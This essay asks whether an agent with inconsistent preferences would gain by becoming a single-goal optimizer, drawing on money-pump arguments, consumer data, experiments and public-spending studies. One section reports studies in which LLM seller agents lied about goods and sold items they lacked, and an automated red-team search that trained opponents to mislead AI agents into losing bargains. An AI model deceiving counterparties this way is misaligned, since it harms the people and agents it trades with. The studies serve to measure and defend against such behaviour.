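# Whether an inconsistent agent would gain or lose by becoming a single-goal optimizer

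## What is an inconsistent agent choosing between?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it wants several things and is unsure what its actions will cause. Its standard model is the expected utility maximizer, an agent that acts as if it gives every possible outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. People, companies and governments don't behave like this. Their preferences conflict, and some of these conflicts make them lose money, time or other things they want. Such an agent could in principle end these losses by becoming a maximizer, but what it would give up depends on what it then maximizes.

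Suppose a pill would make you an expected utility maximizer. Whether you should take it depends on what it would make you value. One version might leave you caring about your family, your work and music, and only stop you from weighing them differently on different days. Another might make you care only about music. Both would make you a maximizer, but the second would also remove most of your current values. It is easy to argue for the first pill and mistakenly think you have argued for the second.

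### Preferences that go round in a circle

Preference has a narrow meaning in this literature. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, defines it by behavior. An agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple pizza if it takes the onion slice when both are on offer. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the outcome the agent chooses always has the higher number. The numbers have no other meaning, so doubling them all would not change the agent's behavior.

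For choices under uncertainty, Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over the possible states of the world *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*, *a*)

Here Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The agent only has to choose as if it calculated all this. A representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose that way. The axioms apply to prospects, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

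- Completeness: between any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third prospect instead.

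Preferences that break any of these are incoherent, or inconsistent: no single utility function can represent them.

The usual example of an inconsistent agent is one with intransitive preferences. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A slice of mushroom is on its way when the seller offers to replace it with pineapple for one penny, and the diner pays. Before the pineapple arrives, the seller offers to swap it for onion, then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less, and nothing in the diner's preferences prevents another round. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with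 a sure loss.

People readily violate independence. In the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, which is the same choice with a coin flip in front of it. Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump too. Before the coin lands, the subject pays a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the coin lands well, switching back guarantees the $1 million, so the subject pays a second penny to switch back.

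Money pumps are a good argument against circular preferences, but a much weaker argument that every departure from the four axioms leaves an agent worse off. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome however tiny its probability, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss. Completeness is also disputed, although Bales suspects that a money pump for it works. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows non-maximizers are liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative. Yudkowsky concedes that the pizza and Allais stories are intuitive demonstrations, not proofs.

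### Why an agent might reform itself

An agent that can examine and rewrite itself has an obvious response to a money pump, which is to make its preferences consistent. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems would do this. His version of the pizza cycle is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives around using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. The traveler loses even if nobody exploits the cycle. Any rivals also have a motive to look for such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection both push agents toward consistency.

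Omohundro argues that competition only pushes an agent to fix the mistakes its competitors have found. A self-improving AI inspecting its own design would consider every vulnerability it could have, including those nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all. This process would end in the rational agent of economics textbooks.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by a slightly different argument. Perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems, so even a very capable AI may be inconsistent somewhere, but humans probably couldn't see where. The AI would look to them like an expected utility maximizer, and Yudkowsky suggests thinking of it as one by default. This claim is about how the AI would appear to humans, and it is compatible with a fair amount of remaining inconsistency.

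Omohundro also says the agent removes its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive". Katja Grace (2021) gives this condition more prominence in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. Grace reconstructs the argument without endorsing it. In this version, advanced AI becomes coherent only up to the point where more coherence isn't worth the resources it takes. Bales lists some of the resources involved. Effort spent on tidying preferences can't be spent on, say, understanding financial markets, and an agent that understands markets badly will lose money there however tidy its preferences are. Checking a large set of preferences against the axioms also takes computation.

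I think it's fair to read this as more than a technicality.

An agent that reforms itself only while it benefits from doing so will fix the money pumps that cause large losses and leave those that cause small ones, so it may stop well short of becoming a single-goal optimizer.

An incentive to change also isn't the same as a change. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's forecast, notes that the theorem behind it doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out roughly what else has to be true before an agent reforms itself without outside help:

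1. The agent can detect the inconsistency. This may be hard, since a cycle is a relation among many preferences and no single preference looks faulty.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
3. The prospect of loss moves the agent toward coherence.
4. The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition is the strangest, though it looks like a formality. The diner lost a penny through swaps that each looked like an improvement. One could conclude that the swaps were a mistake, or equally that losing the penny was fine because the diner approved of each exchange. In a footnote, Grace doubts that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform, judged by the values it holds before the change, but guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

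Given all four conditions, AI Impacts concludes that agents are generally pushed toward coherence, but possibly "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace observes that people still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, which is some evidence that the pressure is weak. This evidence doesn't fully apply to software, which may be able to rewrite itself much more easily than humans can.

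### Four options

An agent that has noticed its own money pump can do one of four things.

An inconsistent agent can stay as it is. If a seller exploits its inconsistency only once a year, and takes a penny each time, that is a small price for not having to think about the problem.

An inconsistent agent can patch, which means adopting a rule that blocks the particular loss without changing its preferences. The diner might resolve never to take back a topping already traded away that evening, and would then end up with onion pizza, a penny poorer but not back to the original topping.

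An inconsistent agent can make the trade-offs between its values consistent while keeping all the values. The diner might settle on onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, and go on enjoying all three. Losing a penny doesn't determine which ranking to adopt, because at least six are consistent and any of them would have stopped the money pump.

The agent can instead consolidate into a single-goal optimizer, which is an expected utility maximizer whose utility depends on only one thing. A consolidated diner might care only about the amount of mushroom pizza in the world, and not about other toppings or the friends at the table.

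Even repairing the inconsistency has a drawback when judged by the agent's original preferences. The repaired diner will pay to get onion instead of mushroom, but the original diner preferred mushroom and would regard this as paying for a worse pizza. Bales makes this point about an AI designing its successor. To break a cycle, the successor has to lack at least one of the original's preferences, and it may then spend resources on things the original didn't want.

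Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects self-reform to produce something like repair, leaving agents similar to their old selves but with less conflict. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on a price of exactly twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as a wish to ride a dolphin. But the process could fail to remove the inconsistency. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently against pears, and corrects this by valuing the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

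*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the companion website to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, is more pessimistic. It agrees that an agent uses its existing preferences to resolve its inner conflicts, and that people who do this commonly settle on a mixture of many values. But in an AI, small accidents early in reflection might let some odd preference win out over all the others, which would be much closer to consolidation. Neither forecast is based on observations of a system that has rewritten its own values, so both are best treated as guesses.

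### Two values, no inconsistency

The four axioms do not favor having one goal over having several. Omohundro illustrates a utility function with a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and needs some way to weigh them. An agent that trades off art and science at a fixed rate is just as consistent as one that values only science.

Suppose a patron has $10 million to spend and values one experiment as much as two paintings. The patron can fund any of four projects: a studio that will produce 3 paintings for $1 million, an academy that will produce 8 paintings for $4 million, an observatory that will run 6 experiments for $5 million, and a laboratory that will run 2 experiments for $5million. The patron does best by funding the studio, the academy and the observatory, which yield 11 paintings and 6 experiments, together worth 23 paintings. No money pump works on this patron, even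 though the patron cares about two things.

Without a fixed exchange rate, the patron might make a series of trades with other patrons like the one Yudkowsky describes with apples and oranges: giving 8 paintings for 2 experiments, then 1 experiment for 2 paintings, then 1 experiment for 3 paintings. The patron ends up with the same 6 experiments but 8 paintings instead of 11, which is a loss at any exchange rate as long as paintings are worth something.

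Suppose the patron responds by spending its whole budget on science. The observatory and the laboratory together run 8 experiments, and there are no paintings. The patron could have had 11 paintings and 6 experiments, so it has given up 11 paintings for 2 more experiments, or five and a half paintings per experiment. Even at its most erratic, it never gave up more than four. Fixing the exchange rate would have saved the three paintings and kept the other eight.

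If the inconsistency can't be repaired, it is less clear whether the patron would gain by caring only about science. After a second round of bad trades, the inconsistent patron is down to 5 paintings and 6 experiments, while the science-only patron has 8 experiments. If an experiment is worth two paintings, staying inconsistent is still slightly better, worth 17 paintings against 16. At four paintings per experiment it is worse, worth 29 against 32. The patron has traded at both rates, so its own values don't determine which one to use.

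The comparison therefore needs two quantities. The first is how much the agent loses by staying inconsistent, which can be expressed as ε, the fraction of its resources lost to incoherence each year. The second is how much it would lose, judged by its current values, if it consolidated around one goal and gave no weight to anything else.

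## How much can others take from an inconsistent agent?

The money pumps in the pizza and Allais stories cost a penny or two because the storytellers chose those amounts. Estimating ε for a real agent requires finding inconsistencies in its behavior and putting a price on them. Economists have tried this with supermarket records, which show both what a household bought and what other goods would have cost.

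### The money pump index

Suppose a household spends $5 on one jar of coffee and two packs of butter in a week when coffee costs $1 a jar and butter costs $2 a pack. The next week the prices swap, and the household spends $5 on two jars of coffee and one pack of butter. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $4, so it paid a dollar extra for the one it chose, and no single ranking of the two baskets explains both choices.

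An exploiter who already owns a copy of the first basket can profit from this. In week one the exploiter sells that basket to the household for $5 and buys the second basket from the shop for $4. In week two the exploiter sells the second basket to the household for $5 and buys the first one back from the shop for $4. The exploiter ends up with the same goods and an extra $2. Apart from the coffee and butter, the example comes from *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024).

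In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this kind of profit into an index. Write *p*ᵏ for the list of prices in period *k*, *x*ᵏ for the basket the household bought then, and *p*ᵏ · *x*ᵏ for the bill. A cycle is a series of periods in which the household could always have afforded the next basket in the series, and at least once would have had money left over. The index for a cycle is

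MPI = Σ *p*ᵏ · (*x*ᵏ − *x*ᵏ⁺¹) / Σ *p*ᵏ · *x*ᵏ

where both sums run over the periods in the cycle, and the basket after the last one is the first one again. The top line is the exploiter's profit and the bottom line is the household's spending. For the coffee and butter, the top line is (5 − 4) + (5 − 4) = 2 and the bottom line is 5 + 5 = 10, so the index is 20%. If a household's purchases contain no cycle at all, some utility function fits everything it bought.

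Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases by brand into 26 four-week baskets. They found that 396 households were inconsistent at least once, but mostly by small amounts. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average food bill of $213 a month. Only a few households had a typical index above 10%. The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

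The 6% figure applies only to the periods in one cycle, so it shouldn't be read as ε. A household whose choices are inconsistent across just one pair of periods out of 26 loses 6% of its food spending in those two periods. That is less than half a percent of its food spending over the two years, and food is only part of what it buys. A household with many separate cycles loses more, and a clever exploiter would pick the most profitable cycles, not the typical ones.

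### Is the 6% real?

Even these small inconsistencies may come from bad data. The records contain shelf prices, but about one purchase in seven was made at a different price, mostly because of coupons. A household that chose consistently at the prices it paid could therefore look inconsistent at the recorded ones. Echenique and colleagues found that if the recorded prices were off by about as much as coupon discounts vary, such errors could explain every household's index. They could rule out this explanation for 5% of the cases only after shrinking the assumed errors to a fifth of that size.

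That result is weaker than it sounds. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their test is biased toward finding people rational, because it compares the index with an upper bound on what the errors could produce. Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, a Bank of Canada working paper, objects that the test treats errors as amounts added to the price, which would allow some true prices to be negative. When Echenique and colleagues had a computer divide each household's budget among products at random, only three or four of the 494 simulated households were inconsistent. So a household can look consistent without having stable preferences, and the real households looked inconsistent far more often than the simulated ones did.

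Another possibility is that people's tastes change. Dunbar calculated money pump costs for about 11,000 households in two US counties from 2001 to 2011, comparing each month's basket with the previous month's. In an average month, 30 to 40% of households had a positive cost. Dunbar interprets this as the cost of changing one's preferences, not as irrationality. If a household permanently loses its taste for butter, an exploiter may profit from the change once, but not repeatedly.

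The evidence for this is mixed. Echenique and colleagues expected that, if tastes change with the seasons, ice cream purchases would be more inconsistent between summer and winter than between winter and spring. Instead, the average inconsistency index was lower between summer and winter (1.52%) than between winter and spring (2.16%).

### Could anyone collect it?

Nobody actually took $12.80 from these households. Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones would drive inconsistent people out of the market. The exploiter in the coffee example doesn't make the household poorer, because the household pays $10 for the two baskets whether it buys them from the exploiter or from the shop. The $2 is money the household could have saved by buying each basket in the week when that basket was cheap. Lanier and colleagues prove more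 generally that the most an exploiter could extract equals the amount the household could have saved while being just as well off, if the household is assigned the utility function that makes its behavior look least wasteful.

A real exploiter would also need to know in week one what the household would buy in week two. The index uses two years of complete records, which no exploiter has at the time of the trades.

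An exploiter can find the most profitable trades without checking every possible cycle, of which there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ with 26 baskets. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that a computer can efficiently find the single most profitable cycle. They also showed that computing a household's mean or median index over all its cycles is computationally hard, but an exploiter doesn't need either figure. Lanier and colleagues showed that the exploiter's best overall strategy can also be found efficiently, because it is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

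An exploiter can sometimes take more than the most profitable single cycle yields. In an example from Lanier and colleagues with four goods and four periods, that cycle yields $5, but running two smaller cycles instead yields $8. Both amounts are easy to calculate once the purchases and prices are known, so an agent can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to protect it.

### What happens when someone tries

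In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence of money pump victims and found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences. None showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices among three or more options. Psychologists have spent decades looking for inconsistencies in people, so if money pumps were a serious danger, one might expect an experiment to have produced a victim.

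They found better evidence on a related inconsistency, the preference reversal. In a classic experiment, subjects see two bets:

- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The safe bet and the risky bet are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but ask for more money when selling the risky one. Suppose a subject prices the safe bet at $3 and the risky bet at $5. An experimenter can sell the subject the risky bet for $5, swap it for the safe bet, which the subject prefers, and then buy the safe bet back for $3. The subject ends up with no bet and $2 less.

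Arkes and colleagues reviewed 1,036 articles on such reversals and found only four studies that tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In all four, the experimenters traded against their subjects' inconsistencies in roughly this way.

- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that the trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%. It didn't make reversals rarer, but they were already uncommon.
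- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before the trading started and 5 after at most two trades. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) started with a reversal rate of 33%. It halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds only 2 of their 54 subjects still showed reversals.

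These people lost money, but most of them soon learned to stop. Such losses add very little to a yearly loss rate unless the exploiter keeps finding new inconsistencies.

People seem to reverse their preferences less often when doing so loses them a lot of money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran six contests between such bets for real money, but nobody traded against the subjects, and the reversals didn't become less common. In some other experiments, taking part in auctions was enough to reduce them. In Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), however, experience of a market eliminated the usual reversal and made the opposite one more frequent.

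Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that other inconsistencies harm people. They found 200 publications on people changing their minds between two options because a third has appeared, and none showed that this left anyone worse off. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions. Only one deserved a closer look, and the bets in that study were hypothetical.

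They add that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none. Almost nobody has looked, as the four studies out of 1,036 articles show. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have found none and had trouble publishing the result. The experiments also made it unusually easy to learn to stop, because the loss came right after the mistake and the same kind of mistake kept recurring. Someone who loses a little every few months, in trades that look different each time, is much less likely to notice.

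### Why exploiters rarely bother with cycles

Bales argues that we don't see such victims because circular preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and is able to. For instance, only someone who can get hold of a rare mineral can exploit an agent's circular preferences about it. An agent that nobody is going to exploit gains nothing by becoming immune to exploitation.

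A company board can have circular preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards in competitive industries decide by majority vote, and Bales infers that such cycles either do little harm in practice or come with benefits that outweigh the harm. We can't tell from the example which is true, or how often boards have circular preferences.

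Bales also points out that exploiters usually have easier methods. Bad employers rely on economic power, fraudsters lie, investors profit from understanding the market better than the people they trade with, and countries threaten each other with armies. These methods work just as well on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. A pizza seller who wants to cheat you can take your money and not deliver the pizza, which is easier than finding out whether your preferences about toppings form a cycle.

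An agent can lose a lot to other people for reasons other than incoherence. If it would lose the same amount after becoming a single-goal optimizer, that loss is no reason to become one and does not belong in ε. Immunity to money pumps still has some value, since a would-be exploiter may have no easier method, but it is worth much less than immunity to exploitation in the ordinary sense.

### AI agents in simulated markets

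AI agents now search for goods and negotiate prices for users. In 2026, several research groups built simulated markets to see how such agents treat each other. Lying causes a lot of damage in these markets.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI sellers dealt with AI buyers who couldn't check a product's quality before paying. Both sides ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A buyer's gain from a purchase was the value of the product's true quality minus a price that depended on its advertised quality. When only their reputation was at stake, sellers overstated quality. The buyers' goal was a single, consistent utility function, but a buyer who maximized it flawlessly could still lose money by believing a false claim.

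Changing the rules of the market helped. Lei and colleagues let sellers back their claims with a deposit. If a buyer showed that a claim was false, the buyer received the deposit minus a fee. Deception fell and overall welfare rose, although Lei and colleagues had not changed the buyers' preferences.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents for 30 days, then handed 20 of the agents to the model being tested and continued for another week. Across five models with ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the tested agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

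The exploiters' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling things they had never owned. If the whole increase came from the other 80 agents, each of them lost a little over $3 a week because of the change in instructions. This is a rough guess because the exploiters could also cheat each other, but it is a substantial loss compared with the $20 a week they had earned by ordinary trading. Having coherent preferences would not prevent such losses, since a buyer who pays for a phone that doesn't exist loses the money either way.

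Losses on this scale don't have to destroy a market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a barter economy of 18 AI agents and added saboteurs in stages, until 16 of the 34 agents were saboteurs. When the honest agents' only protection was talking to each other, their gains fell by 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50. The best protection was a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade, so neither side could take the goods without giving something back. Ng and Shen then tried to defeat the mediator with increasingly deceptive saboteurs. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3% compared with saboteurs that just failed to deliver, but the honest agents still came out ahead in every round.

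I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 13.3%, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In the run with their crudest deceptive saboteurs, the honest agents did 14% better than in the comparison run. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs accidentally gave the others more chances to trade. But the gain could also be luck, in which case a 13.3% loss could be luck too.

None of the three simulations tested agents for circular preferences, so they can't show how much incoherence contributed. But their results fit Bales's expectation that exploiters will lie when lying works.

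### When the exploiter has a copy

The reassuring evidence so far depends on people's exact preferences being hard to find out, and on people remembering who cheated them. Neither has to be true of software. Bales mentions in a footnote that an adversary with an AI's source code might be able to exploit it in ways that don't work on humans, but doesn't pursue the idea.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested something close to this. They kept an AI agent fixed while an automated search improved an opponent that played against the agent repeatedly. The search tried variations of the opponent's instructions, measured the average profit from each, and kept the best, without looking inside the agent.

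In one of their games, two players divide 100 points. Each player has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points of profit to share. A player who refuses gets zero. Before the search, the opponent made an average of 20 to 22 points against each of six models, about half of the available profit. Afterward, it made 39 to 65. All six models lost points on average, from 2.4 for Kimi-K2 to 25 for GPT-OSS-120B, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing the deal.

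The opponent got these results mostly by misleading the models about their situation. A preference cycle couldn't have shown up, because each game ends after one deal. But this kind of search doesn't need to know in advance what is wrong with its target. In a market with repeated trades, it would keep a strategy that exploited a cycle as readily as an equally profitable one that relied on lies.

Having a copy of the agent meets Bales's requirement that the exploiter know the agent's preferences. A shopkeeper learns about a customer by making real offers, and a few bad ones will put the customer on guard. Someone with a copy of an AI agent can make it thousands of offers in private and reset it after each one. The subjects in the arbitrage experiments stopped losing money after about three rounds because they learned from their losses. Resetting the copy prevents it from learning this way,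 while the exploiter keeps the results of every offer. Once the exploiter has a full record of the agent's choices at different prices, they can find the most profitable set of trades with the easy linear program described above.

Copying also changes which weaknesses are worth looking for. Suppose it costs $500 to find an inconsistency that yields $2 per victim. Nobody would spend that to exploit one shopper, since the next shopper probably has different inconsistencies. But if 10,000 users have agents that run on the same model, the same discovery could be worth $20,000. So an inconsistency that is harmless in a person may lead to large losses in a widely used AI model, even if the loss per victim is the same $2.

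An exploiter who understood the agent's code could even predict its choices without testing them. This is difficult with today's language models because their behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that people can't read like an ordinary program. For now, the weights are useful to an exploiter mainly for running a copy of the model. Anyone can download the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, the model that lost most in the bargaining game.

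An exploiter with a perfect copy of the agent still needs a way to trade with it. An agent that owns nothing, or deals only with parties it has good reason to trust, has little to lose. The agent's owner can also use the same search to defend it. Wang, Politi and colleagues collected the games in which each model had done worst, had the model summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. This patch left the model itself unchanged. Against the same opponent, all six models now made a profit, averaging between 1.6 and 9.3 points, still well below the 20 points of an even split. When the researchers let the opponent search again for new weaknesses, most of the patched agents held up in early tests, but a minority needed further rounds of patching.

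## What does inconsistency waste when nobody exploits it?

An agent that trades with nobody is safe from money pumps, but its inconsistency can still waste its resources. It may spend a lot of resources to get something in one place while passing up the same thing in another place where it would take fewer. Parts of the agent with different goals may also use up resources competing with each other.

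### A hospital that pays two prices for a life

Suppose a hospital has $6 million to divide between a stroke ward and a transplant ward. In both wards, each additional million saves fewer lives than the one before.

| Money given to the ward | Lives saved in the stroke ward | Lives saved in the transplant ward |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 12 | 8 |
| Second million | 9 | 5 |
| Third million | 6 | 3 |
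| Fourth million | 4 | 2 |
| Fifth million | 2 | 1 |
| Sixth million | 1 | 0 |

The hospital gives $2 million to the stroke ward and $4 million to the transplant ward, which saves 21 + 18 = 39 lives. The fourth million for transplants saves two people, at $500,000 each. A third million for the stroke ward would save six people, at about $167,000 each. If the hospital cares only about how many people it saves, no value it could put on a life explains why it pays $500,000 to save a transplant patient but won't pay $167,000 to save a stroke patient.

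Moving $1 million from transplants to strokes loses two lives and saves six, which brings the total saved to 43. Moving another million loses three and saves four, for a total of 44. Moving a third would lose five to save two, so the hospital should stop after the second, when it saves five more people than before on the same budget. Alternatively, it could have spent $3 million on strokes and $2 million on transplants, saving 40 people, one more than before, with $1 million left over. By that measure, its inconsistency was wasting at least a sixth of its budget.

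After the change, everything the hospital does fits one rule, which is to fund whatever saves a life for less than $300,000 and nothing that costs more. This is a repair, since the hospital still treats both kinds of patient. If it had instead consolidated around stroke patients, it would have spent all $6 million on them and saved 34 people, five fewer than it saved while it was inconsistent.

### The same calculation for a country

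Tammy Tengs and John Graham did this calculation for the United States in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). They collected national estimates of the costs and benefits of 185 life-saving measures, including medical treatments, safety rules and pollution controls. They also estimated how widely the country used each one, partly by asking experts.

Tengs summarized the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the cheapest measures first would have saved about 1,230,000 years. In the 1996 study, this came to 60,200 more lives saved a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives and spent $31.1 billion less. This saving is larger than the $21.4 billion being spent because some of the measures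 pay for themselves. When doctors advise pregnant smokers to quit, for instance, the later savings on medical care exceed the cost of the doctors' time, yet only about 80% of these women were getting the advice.

Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus plants to the screening program would add 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per year of life, the cut would shorten the lives of people near the plants by about three days in total. In a larger set of 587 measures, the median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances (Tengs et al., 1995, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*).

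The law professor Lisa Heinzerling thinks the study exaggerates the waste. Heinzerling (2002) points out in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the government never put 79 of those into effect. But Tengs testified that the study had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use when no agency required them. If nobody was spending money on those measures, there was none to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some might have been used even without a rule. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would volunteer for controls this expensive.

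This objection probably doesn't remove most of the result, because Tengs put the cost of all 139 government regulations in the study at $4.11 billion, about a fifth of the total spending. But the objection does make the exact figures unreliable, and so does the study's listing of some measures several times. In the 1995 data, the cost of controlling arsenic at glass factories is $2.3 million per year of life saved by one estimate and $51 million by another. A country may therefore seem to pay two prices for the same thing only because two analysts disagree.

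Heinzerling also objects that the study counts only years of life. Pollution controls also prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect ecosystems. If a country wants these things too, some of the money that seems wasted is buying them. Likewise, if we judge an agent with several values by only one of them, everything it spends on the others looks wasted.

Even a perfect version of the study would be only a rough guide to how much a single agent wastes. No US official can take $45,000 from a phosphorus company and give it to a maternity ward. Different people pay for the two programs, under different laws, and each payer may be consistent. A single agent with one budget can move its money much more easily, so it should be able to fix a gap this large once it notices. But analysts have published hundreds of studies of what it costs to save a life, and the country still didn't equalize the costs.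 An agent that has never compared its own spending this way could be doing worse.

### When parts of an agent compete

Many agents have parts that want different things and can act separately. Suppose a company has $100 million for new projects and five divisions that each want it. Each division can use its own staff and money to lobby head office, and it gets a share of the $100 million equal to its share of the total lobbying. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

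Write *V* for the pot, *x*ᵢ for what division *i* spends on lobbying, and *X* for what all *n* divisions spend together. Division *i* ends up with

*V* · *x*ᵢ / *X* − *x*ᵢ

which is its share of the pot minus its spending. One more dollar of lobbying increases its share by *V* · (*X* − *x*ᵢ) / *X*² dollars. It gains by spending more as long as this is above one dollar, so it stops when

*V* · (*X* − *x*ᵢ) / *X*² = 1

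If the divisions are equal, they all spend the same amount *x*, and *X* = *nx*. Putting this into the equation gives *x* = *V* · (*n* − 1) / *n*², so the total is

*X* = *V* · (*n* − 1) / *n*

Two divisions therefore waste half the value of the pot, five waste 80%, and ten waste 90%. In the company with five divisions, each one spends $16 million to win $20 million, which it would have received anyway if nobody had lobbied.

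No division can fix this alone. If one stops lobbying, it gets nothing. If all five cut their lobbying to $1 million, each comes out $19 million ahead instead of $4 million. But any one of them could then go back to spending $16 million, win 80% of the pot and come out $64 million ahead.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the assumption that shares are proportional to spending. If shares are proportional to the square root of spending, extra lobbying has less effect, and five divisions spend only 40% of the contested money on it. If head office ignores lobbying, the divisions have no reason to spend anything. Some lobbying may also be useful, because it tells head office which projects are good. The loss is also a fraction of only the contested money, so if a tenth of the company's resources is contested each year, losing 80% of that adds 8 percentage points to ε.

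The model also requires the agent to have parts that can spend resources working against each other. Companies and governments have such parts. The diner with circular pizza preferences may not, since a preference for onion has no resources of its own to use against a preference for mushroom. So an agent can have very inconsistent preferences and lose nothing in this way.

Suppose the five divisions sign an agreement to split the pot equally and not lobby. If the agreement costs $5 million to negotiate and enforce, the company's loss falls from $80 million to $5 million, and each division ends up with $19 million. Even if it cost $79 million, every division would be slightly better off. The agreement has to be enforceable, because once nobody is lobbying, a division could take the whole pot by spending a dollar.

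The company could also end the contest by closing four of the divisions, which is the equivalent of consolidation. This would leave $100 million for one kind of project, whereas the agreement leaves $95 million for five kinds. If an enforceable agreement is available, consolidation saves only the $5 million cost of bargaining, and the company gives up four of its five goals.

### Inconsistent people who scored higher

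Arkes and colleagues, whose review found little evidence that incoherence harms people, knew of only one experiment that tested whether it helps. In that experiment, reported in *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and 32 choices involving risk.

Berg and colleagues asked subjects to choose between $65 today and about $76 in a month. Another question offered the same sums, but with both dates a year later. Someone who takes the $65 in the first case and waits for the $76 in the second is time-inconsistent, because the extra wait is one month in both cases. By this kind of test, 758 of the 881 subjects were inconsistent at least once. They also found 553 subjects whose choices between gambles didn't fit expected utility theory.

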